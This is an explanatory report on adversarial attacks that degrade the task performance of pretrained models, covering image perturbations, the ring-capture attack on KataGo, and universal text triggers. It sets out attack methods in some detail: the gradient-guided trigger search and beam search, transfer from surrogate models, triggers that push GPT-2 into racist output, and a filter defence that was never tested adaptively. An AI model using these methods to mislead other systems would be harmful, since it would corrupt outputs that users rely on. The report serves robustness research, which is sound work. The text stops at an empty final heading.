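# Adversarial attacks on the task performance of broadly pretrained models

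## What does it mean to attack a model's ability rather than its refusals?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model err. The change may be a faint pattern over a photograph, a few meaningless words before a film review, or an irrelevant sentence in a math problem. Researchers showed in 2013 that such changes fool otherwise accurate image classifiers, and they have since found similar weaknesses in systems that read text and transcribe speech. Most of the models attacked in early studies had been trained on one dataset for one task. Today's leading models are trained on a large part of the public web before being adapted to specific tasks. This broad training might make them harder to mislead, an idea this report calls the breadth hypothesis.

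### Broad pretraining

Broad pretraining means training a model on very large and varied data, such as web text or captioned images, before any training for a particular task. There is no exact threshold for how varied the data must be, but the policy paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposes calling data broad if they cover many economically or strategically useful tasks. Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, would qualify by that standard, but a set of weather records would not. Developers adapt one broadly pretrained model to many uses, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that every adapted model inherits the defects of the original.

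A large language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large amount of text. Developers then usually train it further on a much smaller set of example answers and human judgements. According to a guide to attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025), this stage serves partly to curb harmful outputs, and it is where a chatbot learns to refuse some requests.

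CLIP, a model from OpenAI, applies broad pretraining to images. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks together, one to turn images into vectors and the other to do the same for text. In each batch of N pairs, training moves the vectors of the N true pairs closer together and those of the N² − N mismatched pairs further apart. To label a photo, a user writes out the candidate labels, and CLIP picks the one whose vector is closest to the photo's. CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo benchmark this way, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photos that ResNet-50 was trained on.

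### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a network that correctly labels a photo of a panda but gives a different answer for a copy that looks identical to the human eye.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the formal definition. Let f be the classifier, x a natural input and y its true label. An adversarial example is an input x′ for which the distance ‖x′ − x‖ is small and f(x′) ≠ y. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer t, so that f(x′) = t, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel value. The maximum distance allowed is the perturbation budget, ε. It is usually written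 as a fraction of 255, because ordinary digital images store each value on a scale from 0 to 255, and a typical budget is 8/255.

The standard way to find x′ is to adjust the image's pixels to raise the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. Training lowers this loss by adjusting the model's weights, which the attacker leaves unchanged. Each step of the attack moves the image a little in the direction that raises the loss fastest (the gradient), then clips any pixel that falls outside the budget. After up to a thousand or so steps, the model often gets the resulting image wrong.

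Attacks on simple spam filters go back to 2004, but the modern subject starts with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, label a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches after changes that a viewer could hardly see. Ordinary sensitivity to noise does not explain this, because random noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits almost unreadable left about half of them correctly classified, whereas much fainter adversarial changes left none. Many of the altered inputs also fooled networks trained on entirely separate data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a model adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the total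 by εmn, so invisible changes across a large image add up to a large shift. A single gradient step based on this idea changed the answer of the classifier GoogLeNet without changing any pixel by more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Jia and Liang (2017) extended adversarial examples to language in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They took questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question without answering it. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, one system changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean, a name from an added sentence about "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75% to 36%.

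Jia and Liang noticed that attacks on image classifiers exploit oversensitivity, because the classifier's output changes when the picture's meaning hasn't. Their own attack exploits the opposite fault in reading systems, which fail to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares its words. A robust model must therefore ignore changes that don't affect meaning and respond to those that do, and improving one ability doesn't necessarily improve the other.

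### Ability and refusal

All the attacks so far are capability attacks. A capability attack changes an input, but not the right answer, so that a model fails at a task it can otherwise do. For example, the model might misread a review, mislabel a photo or get a sum wrong. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. NIST classifies the two by the attacker's aim. A capability attack is an "integrity violation", where the attacker makes a system perform badly at its intended job, and a jailbreak is "misuse enablement", where the attacker gets round restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use. A successful jailbreak overcomes the later training that taught the model to refuse, but may leave its abilities fully intact.

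Capability attacks are also easier to score. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that misclassification can be checked objectively, whereas "harmful" output has no formal definition. Researchers often have another language model judge harmfulness, and that model can itself be wrong or be attacked. The correct output of a classifier also depends on the input, since it should answer "guacamole" for guacamole but not for a cat, while instructions for building explosives should not appear for any input. Limiting how far an attacker may alter the original input is therefore useful for studying misclassification but has little meaning for harmful output.

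Attacks on ability and attacks on refusals differ in what counts as success, but their search methods overlap a good deal. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) used greedy coordinate gradient, a search method best known from jailbreaks, to make language models misclassify spam and film reviews. Most research on attacking language models has focused on jailbreaks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 430 attack types from 932 security papers, and 316 of those types are jailbreaks.

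### What the attacker can see and reuse

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, which may include confidence scores or only the final label. This limited access is often enough to fool image classifiers, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. White-box tests assume an unusually well-informed attacker, but they better indicate how badly a model can fail.

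An attacker who lacks the access needed to attack the victim model directly can build the attack on a surrogate, a model that is open to inspection, and then try to transfer it to the victim. How well this works depends heavily on the attack. Jia and Liang tuned strings of common words and question words against a system called BiDAF and cut its score from 75.5 to 4.8, but the same strings only lowered the score of another system, Match-LSTM, from 71.4 to 58.4. Their grammatical distractor sentences transferred much better. Those chosen against BiDAF lowered its score to 34.3 and Match-LSTM's to 32.7. A failed transfer is weak evidence that the victim is robust, since an attack aimed at it directly might well succeed.

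Most attacks are made for a single input, but a universal attack is a fixed change that causes errors on many inputs. It is called a universal trigger if it is text and a universal perturbation if it is a pattern of pixel changes. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) found triggers by searching for the words that most raised the chance of a chosen wrong answer, averaged over a set of inputs. Universal attacks matter for security because once one person finds a trigger, anyone can use it with no further access to the model. They are also more informative about the model, because a phrase that works on thousands of inputs points to a general weakness, while an error on one altered sentence may be specific to that sentence.

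### Measuring the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of right answers on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is the share on attacked inputs. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, calls clean accuracy "standard accuracy". The attack success rate is the share of the model's originally right answers that become wrong after the attack.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and after an attack it still answers 630 of those correctly. Its clean accuracy is 90%. The attack turned 270 of the 900 right answers into wrong ones, so the attack success rate is 30%. If the 100 questions the model originally missed also count as wrong under attack, its robust accuracy is 63%, or 0.90 × (1 − 0.30).

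A weaker model might answer 600 of the questions correctly and still get 540 of those right under attack. Its robust accuracy would be only 54%, which is worse than the stronger model's, but its attack success rate would be 10%, which is much better. Howe and colleagues count only the items that a model first got right, because otherwise a mistake could reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness. This matters whenever a study compares a broadly trained model with a narrow one, because their clean accuracies often differ. Studies also define a successful attack differently. In their reading-comprehension tests, Wallace and colleagues count a success only when the model returns exactly the phrase that the attacker chose, which is harder to achieve than any wrong answer.

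### Keeping the right answer fixed

An attack that changes a model's output shows a weakness only if the correct answer has stayed the same. Swapping a photo of a cat for a photo of a dog also changes a classifier's output, but the new output is correct. With images, a small perturbation budget more or less guarantees that the correct answer stays the same. This is harder to ensure with text, since one changed word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

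Some researchers design the attack or the task to ensure that the correct answer stays the same. Wallace and colleagues barred a list of sentiment words from their triggers for film reviews, so that the search could not just add "amazing" to a negative review. Howe and colleagues used six classification tasks. Two are designed so that the added text cannot change the correct answer, and for the other four they checked a random sample by hand.

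Jia and Liang had crowdworkers correct the grammar of each machine-made distractor, and three others removed any that was ungrammatical or contradicted the true answer. They then read 100 of the cases in which a system had failed and found one where the added sentence could pass as an answer. They also gave the altered paragraphs to people, whose score fell from 92.6 to 79.5. Much of this drop arose because the attack kept the worst result from up to five versions of each question, which gave people up to five chances to slip. With one randomly chosen distractor, they scored 89.2. When the systems failed, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. A human comparison is the most convincing check available, but also the most expensive.

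### Why surviving known attacks proves little

One successful attack is enough to prove that a model has a weakness, but a model that survives a list of attacks may still be vulnerable to others. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on paragraphs with distractors, and its score under attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. This is a form of adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs paired with their right answers. They then moved the distractor from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used a different set of fake answers. The retrained model's score dropped to 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the model without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid certain names as answers.

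A serious test therefore uses adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. The paper also recommends running several attacks and scoring each input by the one that does the most damage.

Even researchers who try to do this often fall short. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had come with adaptive tests by their own creators, and reduced the accuracy of every one below its published figure. One defence made the network's output change sharply with tiny changes in the input. This made the gradient useless as a guide, so standard attacks found few of the errors that were still there. No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences. Choosing an attack is also difficult because published evaluations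 of attack algorithms often have methodological flaws, according to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025).

A reported robust accuracy is best read as an upper limit that a better attack may lower. This caution matters even more for large language models. Independent researchers have broken more than 50 published defences, but *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that such re-testing will be rarer for language models, because they are expensive to run and attacks on them are inefficient. Some of the apparent robustness of the largest models may only reflect how little anyone has tried to break them.

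## Why would broad training be expected to make a model robust?

The strongest programs for the board game Go learned by playing against themselves, and they have blind spots that human players do not share. If narrow experience caused those blind spots, broader training might remove them. CLIP, which was broadly trained, performs unusually well on pictures unlike those in the standard benchmark, which is another reason to expect breadth to help. Neither case directly tests whether broad training protects against attacks, because the Go programs are not broadly trained and nobody had altered CLIP's pictures to mislead it.

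### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and a group that loses its last liberty is captured and removed from the board. The opponent normally cannot capture a group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes.

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A search then tries out those moves, using the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. The number of "visits" per move measures how much searching the program does. KataGo trains by using this search to play games against itself, and its network learns to predict the moves the search rated highest and the results of the games.

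Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary with a similar method, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. Their first adversary beat KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which lost the game on a scoring technicality. They blocked that trick with a fixed rule and trained a second adversary, which won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

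This adversary plays ordinary Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

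Unlike most attacks on image classifiers, this one has no perturbation budget, because the attacker may play any legal move. A person can also see what has gone wrong, whereas the pattern that makes a classifier mislabel a panda means nothing to a human viewer.

### Wu's explanation

Wu thinks that KataGo miscounts the liberties of large rings. KataGo's network is mostly convolutional, so in each layer every point on the board combines information from its immediate neighbours. Information about one end of a group therefore takes many layers to reach the other.

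An easy way to count liberties in such a network is to pass running totals along the group. If a stone receives a total of three liberties from the stones to its east and has one empty point directly to its north, it passes a total of four to its western neighbour. Another total travels in the opposite direction, and adding the two gives the count for the whole group. This works on any group shaped like a tree, with branches that never rejoin, because each liberty reaches a given stone by only one route.

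On a ring, the totals can travel all the way round to where they started. The network then adds the same liberties a second or third time, so a ring that is about to be captured looks safe. To count correctly, the network would have to track which points the total already includes, which takes more capacity and is harder to learn. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble, because a few layers can take in the whole shape and such shapes appear constantly. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt arise in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the simple method is right more than 99.9% of the time and training puts little pressure on the network to replace it.

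Wu was over 70% confident in the outline of this account, and some good evidence supports it. When he edited misjudged positions to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded, the network no longer misjudged them. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without, and found that the network's internal activity diverged sharply in a few channels of one layer. The KataGo team also began to start a small share of self-play games from positions that already contained rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. Within two months, the network's judgements of many such positions had changed greatly.

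### Network design, self-play or missing data?

Wu attributes the weakness to both a network that works locally and a shortage of training examples. Others put more weight on the network's architecture. If convolution makes large rings hard to detect at all, more training examples might only move the weakness from one kind of ring to another.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested whether the weakness depends on convolution by training a Go program built on a vision transformer, a network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information within one layer. The program reached the level of top human players when given enough search. The original adversary loses to amateurs and had never played the new program, yet it won 2.5% of their games at 512 visits. After further training against the program, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits,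 still by capturing rings. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might behave differently.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely remaining cause. An idealised form of self-play would in theory end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a real program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its misjudgements. For example, if it wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, it won't try to attack one when playing either side.

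A later experiment suggests that self-play, too, is an incomplete explanation. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. The adversary won 70.44% of games against the purely convolutional network and 23.91% against a network that also had some transformer layers. Network design evidently matters a good deal, and learning from human games did not prevent the problem. However, this test was less severe than the one by Tseng and colleagues. Every game started with a ring already on the board, and the researchers did not retrain the adversary against the new networks, so the lower figure may overstate the mixed design's robustness.

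A shortage of rings in the training games fits all these results best. Rings are rare in human games as well as in self-play. Wu estimates that a notable case appears in top-level human tournaments only once every few years. But if the shortage were the only cause, adding rings to the training games should have fixed the problem, and so far it has not.

The extra positions made KataGo almost immune to the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits. By May 2024 KataGo had received more than twice as much of this training, but Tseng and colleagues still produced an adversary that won 56% of games at 65,536 visits, using a bigger and more oblong ring. They also tried nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, in which the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker. The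 final defender could beat every earlier attacker, but the last attacker won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits, with about a quarter of the defender's computing power. Human players find all these rings about equally easy to handle.

In a forum discussion of the defence study, under the post *Beyond the Board*, Wu pointed out that there are many kinds of ring. A ring can be large or small, have a big eye or none, and race for liberties against groups inside it, outside it or both. Self-play covers ordinary liberty races fairly well, but too little of that learning carries over to rings. Each new adversary finds and exploits one of the many remaining flaws.

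Tseng and colleagues found another weakness, which doesn't involve a ring. Their "gift" adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board prevents it from recapturing. The adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it wins less often when KataGo searches more. Wu found that KataGo's predictions in these positions are the same under every version of the repetition rule. The choice of version almost never affects the best move, so the network had probably learned to ignore it. This supports the idea that rarity is what matters, because the mistake doesn't involve tracing a long loop.

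By 2026, KataGo evaluated the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, according to Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Wu still considered the underlying problem unsolved, because the training examples will always lack some unusual combination of ring, eyes and liberties. He said people can usually grasp the idea once someone explains it, but neural networks seem to need examples of nearly every variation.

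The evidence from Go therefore gives only qualified support to the breadth hypothesis. It suggests that missing data create blind spots and that supplying the data removes many of them, but also that a network may learn much less from each new example than a person would. Language models may learn in the same piecemeal way, in which case even the whole web may leave plenty of gaps. But broad training may also teach them more general concepts, so that they need far fewer examples of each rare case. The KataGo results cannot show which is true, because KataGo's added training consisted only of more Go.

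### What CLIP adds

Image classifiers tend to do worse on pictures that differ in style or origin from their training pictures. Such a change in input is called a natural distribution shift when no attacker causes it. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven collections of such pictures, which included sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. ResNet-101, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, makes five times as many mistakes on these collections as on ImageNet's own test photos. CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the other collections by up to 75%.

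Broad training could plausibly make a model more robust because a classifier trained on a single dataset can learn patterns that happen to hold only there, and these mislead it on other data. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, so it had less chance to learn patterns peculiar to that dataset.

It is less clear that breadth caused this robustness. CLIP also differed from the usual classifiers in learning from captions and in not being trained on ImageNet. To start separating these factors, Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's image features and fitted a simple classifier to them using ImageNet's labelled photos. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven collections fell slightly. CLIP lost almost all of its advantage over other classifiers that were equally accurate on ImageNet. The pretraining had not changed, so broad pretraining alone cannot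 guarantee the benefit. A developer who adapts a broad model to a narrow task might lose much of its robustness.

Natural shifts also pose a different problem from attacks. A collection of sketches tests a model's average performance on pictures that people happened to draw, while an attack searches for the worst altered version of a single picture. A model could therefore label nearly every sketch correctly and still have an adversarial example very close to each one. Radford and colleagues also kept natural shifts separate from adversarial attacks, because earlier research had found that techniques that help with artificially altered images often don't help consistently with natural changes.

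### Does robustness come with scale?

Two commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether scale makes models robust, in a discussion under Barak and Edelman's essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. One said that adversarial robustness is much harder to achieve than ordinary accuracy and does not come automatically with scale. The other replied that nobody yet knows whether this is true, because the Go program KataGo is tiny beside a large language model and the few studies of scale suggested that robustness does improve with it. A theoretical result, the law of robustness, also links robustness to very large networks. On this view, the long record of broken defences may show only that small networks cannot be made robust.

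The first commenter answered with data from image classifiers. Models trained on more data did better on natural distribution shifts than their ordinary accuracy would predict, and CLIP clearly did. The extra data mostly didn't help in this way against adversarial perturbations, where adversarial training helped far more. The commenter added that even if defences fail on small models, that is no evidence that size alone would make large models robust.

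That last point seems right. The broken defences are compatible with either view, so the case for scale needs evidence from large models. The image data are more directly relevant and favour the sceptic, but they concern small pixel changes, only one kind of attack.

Both commenters also treated bigger models and more data as interchangeable, and the sceptic said the two should have roughly similar effects. The breadth hypothesis requires distinguishing them. If KataGo had a hundred times as many parameters and trained on a hundred times as many of its own games, it would be much larger, but its training would be hardly any broader.

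### Three versions of the breadth hypothesis

The claim that broad training makes models robust can mean at least three different things, and evidence against one may not be evidence against the others.

The **sufficiency** version holds that enough breadth makes a model robust. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) attributes a similar assumption to many safety researchers, that robustness problems will solve themselves as systems become more capable and general, and disputes it. If sufficiency is true, attacks on the most broadly trained models should mostly fail, even when the attacker adapts to the model and has a reasonable amount of computing power. An attack that needs few resources and reliably makes such a model fail at tasks it normally does well would count heavily against sufficiency. Someone defending sufficiency could always reply that the model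 was still not broad enough, but that reply becomes hard to take seriously if each generation of models has wider training and attacks remain about as easy. KataGo refutes the related idea that a high enough level of skill makes a system robust, but it does not refute sufficiency, because it has almost no breadth.

The **comparison** version claims only that, other things equal, more breadth makes attacks harder. If two models are alike in size, design, clean accuracy and later training, the one trained on more varied data should have a lower attack success rate or take more effort to attack. A successful attack on a broad model doesn't refute this, since a narrower model might have failed even more often. But if well-matched models do equally well, or the narrower one does better, the comparison version is wrong for that kind of attack. Such pairs are rare, because developers usually increase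 variety, quantity and model size together. The attacks on both models also have to be equally strong, so it isn't enough to develop an attack on the narrow model and reuse it on the broad one.

According to the **coverage** version, broad training removes only the blind spots that come from missing kinds of input. Evidence from Go supports this version most directly. If it is correct, broad training should help with sketches, unusual phrasings and rare board positions once the training data contain enough of them. It should do little against pixel changes computed to fool one particular network, because no collection of web images contains such patterns. Results would count against this version if they showed that breadth alone gives strong protection against computed perturbations, or that models keep failing on kinds of input that are common in their training data.

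Whether a failure is evidence against coverage depends on what counts as a "kind" of input. KataGo's later versions trained on many rings and still lost to new ones. This is evidence against coverage if all rings are one kind, but not if every combination of size, eyes and liberties is its own kind. With kinds defined that narrowly, however, almost any failure would be consistent with coverage, because an input is nearly always new in some respect. A fair test requires specifying in advance which inputs the training data cover, which is difficult even for developers when their models are trained on much of the public web.

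## Can one short phrase break a language model on every input?

In 2019 Wallace and colleagues found universal triggers for several small classifiers, and in one case a single added word brought accuracy almost to zero. But the breadth hypothesis predicts that small classifiers trained on one dataset will be vulnerable. Researchers have since run similar searches against broadly pretrained models. Those models fail too, though how badly depends heavily on the search and on how developers adapted the model.

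### How the search works

Let x be an input from a dataset, t the trigger and ỹ the wrong answer that the attacker wants. The model f receives the trigger and the input joined together, and the loss L measures how far its output is from ỹ. The attacker looks for the trigger with the lowest average loss over the dataset:

t* = argmin_t E_x [ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ]

The E stands for the average over inputs, which favours words that work widely over words that happen to suit one sentence.

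Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 27 trillion three-word triggers, and the attacker would have to test each on many inputs. Attacks on images avoid this problem by moving every pixel slightly along the gradient, but there is no word slightly to one side of "the". Wallace and colleagues therefore adapted a shortcut from an earlier attack called HotFlip. A language model represents each word as a vector, called its embedding. If the trigger now contains a word with embedding e, the effect of swapping in a word with embedding e′ is roughly

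change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the current word's embedding, averaged over a batch of inputs.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the current word is at (1, 2), and the gradient is (0.5, −1). A candidate word at (0, 4) differs from the current one by (−1, 2), so the estimated change is −0.5 − 2 = −2.5, a large improvement for the attacker. A candidate at (2, 1) differs by (1, −1), so the estimate is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which is worse for the attacker. One gradient calculation is enough to estimate the change for every word in the vocabulary.

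The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and word swaps are rarely small. The search therefore runs the model on the most promising candidates for each position, perhaps 20, to find their true losses. It starts with a filler such as "the the the" and works through the positions from left to right. A beam search keeps several of the best partial triggers at each step, perhaps five, in case the best first word combines badly with the others. Keeping several made little or no difference against classifiers but helped a lot against reading-comprehension systems. The search then repeats on new batches of inputs.

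### What the triggers did to small classifiers

The first target was an LSTM, a network that processes text one word at a time, trained on a single collection of film reviews to classify them as positive or negative. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which, when placed in front of positive reviews, cut accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. For negative reviews it returned "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further. On positive reviews, accuracy fell to 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger.

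The other classification task used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. Placing the word "nobody" before the second sentence cut accuracy on the entailment pairs from 89.49% to 0.03% for one network, ESIM, and from 89.46% to 0.15% for another, Decomposable Attention.

"Nobody" is a negative word, so it might alter what the second sentence means. The result is ungrammatical, but a person trying to make sense of it could well lean towards contradiction. But the neutral word "championship" was almost as damaging, leaving ESIM with 0.83% accuracy, so a change of meaning cannot be the whole explanation.

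All these classifiers were small, and each was trained for its task on a single dataset. Most used fixed word vectors, which contain some information from a larger body of text. A few used ELMo, a pretrained language model that gives each word a vector depending on the words around it, but they were still vulnerable. Adding "nobody" reduced the accuracy of a Decomposable Attention model with ELMo vectors from 90.88% to 0.50%, although the search that found the word had not used this model. In the film-review task, adding one made-up four-character word reduced an ELMo-based classifier's accuracy from 89.1% to 51.5%.

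### Blind spots from a narrow dataset

The SNLI triggers have a fairly simple explanation. For each label, Wallace and colleagues ranked every word by how much more often than chance it appeared in the second sentence of pairs with that label. "Nobody" ranked first for contradiction. The people who wrote SNLI's contradictions had evidently used the word often, and the classifiers had learned to treat it as nearly conclusive evidence of contradiction.

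If that is right, an attacker should be able to skip the search and use words that are common in contradictions. This worked on entailment pairs, where "no" cut the accuracy of Decomposable Attention to 2.26%, "tv" to 1.45% and "naked" to 3.77%. The explanation also fits the triggers' one poor result, on contradiction pairs, where accuracy fell by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average. Classifiers tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger cannot increase that overlap for every pair.

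In reading comprehension, the triggers contained a wrong answer chosen in advance, and the system BiDAF returned that answer for 48.3% of "who" questions. When the researchers cut each question down to the single word "who", the rate rose to 100%. BiDAF was therefore largely picking out something that looked like a person's name in a suitable position. But triggers built from words that often appear next to correct answers were barely better than the planted answer alone, so simple word associations explain only part of the effect.

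The coverage version of the breadth hypothesis is plausible here, because a model that had seen "nobody" in millions of ordinary sentences should be less likely to treat it as a sign of contradiction. But the ELMo result suggests a limit. ELMo had learned from general text, but the classifier built on it still learned what "contradiction" means from SNLI alone, so it also picked up that dataset's accidental patterns.

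The only broadly pretrained model attacked in the 2019 study was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained on web pages. The trigger made the smallest version produce explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples, and it worked nearly as often on a version three times as large. This was a serious failure, but GPT-2 was continuing text freely, a task with no correct answer. The experiment is therefore closer to using suffixes to defeat refusals than to a capability attack.

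### Fine-tuned versions of pretrained models

Developers commonly adapt a pretrained model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on labelled examples of one task. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) attacked a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a compact version of Google's pretrained language model BERT. Five added tokens cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and ten cut it to 0.4%. On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 10% with five tokens and 1.6% with ten.

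These figures are worse than those for the 2019 LSTM, which still got 13% of positive reviews right with ten words in front of them. But the comparison isn't fair, because Subhash and colleagues do not print the triggers they used on DistilBERT, and the wording matters in this task. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, ran the search on film reviews and got triggers such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A positive review that starts with those words is arguably no longer positive. In the same study, the handwritten phrase "bad bad bad" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 38%, which is hardly a flaw in the model, since the added words are negative.

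In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) looked for triggers that a reader might overlook, and barred sentiment words, as Wallace and colleagues had. They searched the inputs of a text generator trained to produce ordinary English, rather than choosing words one at a time. One of the resulting triggers, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", cut an LSTM's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.00% to 26.95%. In a survey, people judged 44% of these triggers to be natural text, compared with 23% of those made with Wallace and colleagues' 2019 method and 83% of real sentences.

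Song and colleagues then tested whether triggers made for the LSTM would transfer to a classifier built on BERT. Its accuracy fell by about 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones, from a little over 90% in both cases. Triggers made for BERT lowered the LSTM's accuracy by about 41 and 25 points, respectively. The average drop was about 33 points in each direction. This is a rough test of whether pretraining protects against triggers, because BERT and the LSTM also differ in design and size, but the results show no sign that it helped.

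### Triggers found before the task exists

All the attacks so far used a classifier already trained for the task. A pretrained model might also pass on its own weaknesses to classifiers built from it. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) looked for such weaknesses in RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT trained to predict hidden words in books, Wikipedia and web pages. They hid a word in each of 512 Wikipedia passages and used the 2019 search to find three- and five-token triggers that made the model less likely to predict the hidden word. The search used no labelled data and did not target a particular task.

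The study tested the triggers on two kinds of classifier. Conventional fine-tuning adds a new output layer to the pretrained model and trains the whole model on labelled examples. Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the fill-in-the-blank format from pretraining. To classify a film review, for example, the model fills the gap in "It was a ___ movie", and the developer takes "good" or "bad" as the label. The prompt-based method works well with very few examples, and most of the classifiers in the study learned from only 16 per class.

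The triggers carried over to the prompt-based classifiers. Across six tasks, including detecting fake news and hate speech, the best set of triggers had an average success rate of 49.9%. An input counted as broken if any one of three triggers changed the answer, so this rate is higher than it would be for a single trigger. Random words, scored the same way, averaged about 18%. The triggers also worked on prompt-based classifiers built from BERT-large, a different pretrained model, with an average success rate of about 41%.

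Conventionally fine-tuned classifiers were barely affected. Triggers designed for them averaged about 9%, compared with 7% for random words. Xu and colleagues found that conventional fine-tuning greatly changes the internal vector that the output layer uses, so a trigger tuned to the original model loses most of its effect. This protection is probably narrow, because the attacker in this experiment never had access to the finished classifier. Subhash and colleagues searched for triggers directly on their finished classifier and broke it almost completely. Giving the prompt-based classifiers more labelled examples also weakened the triggers.

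Many of the triggers resemble stray text from web pages, such as "Videos Loading Replay" and "Email Cancel Send". Xu and colleagues blame uncleaned web text in the pretraining data, from which the model may have learned misleading associations with buttons and menus. Web-scale data fill gaps that a small dataset leaves, but they also contain accidental patterns that a collection of film reviews would not, so training on broader data may replace one set of false cues with another.

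A simple filter used GPT-2 to find and delete words that made a sentence less probable. On the two tasks tested, it lowered the attacks' success rates by 15 to 48 points and ordinary accuracy by 2.5 to 5 points. Xu and colleagues did not report an attack designed to get past the filter. Song and colleagues' natural-sounding triggers might well get past it, since GPT-2 rated those for SNLI as more probable than the dataset's own sentences.

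### Does a nonsense trigger have a hidden meaning?

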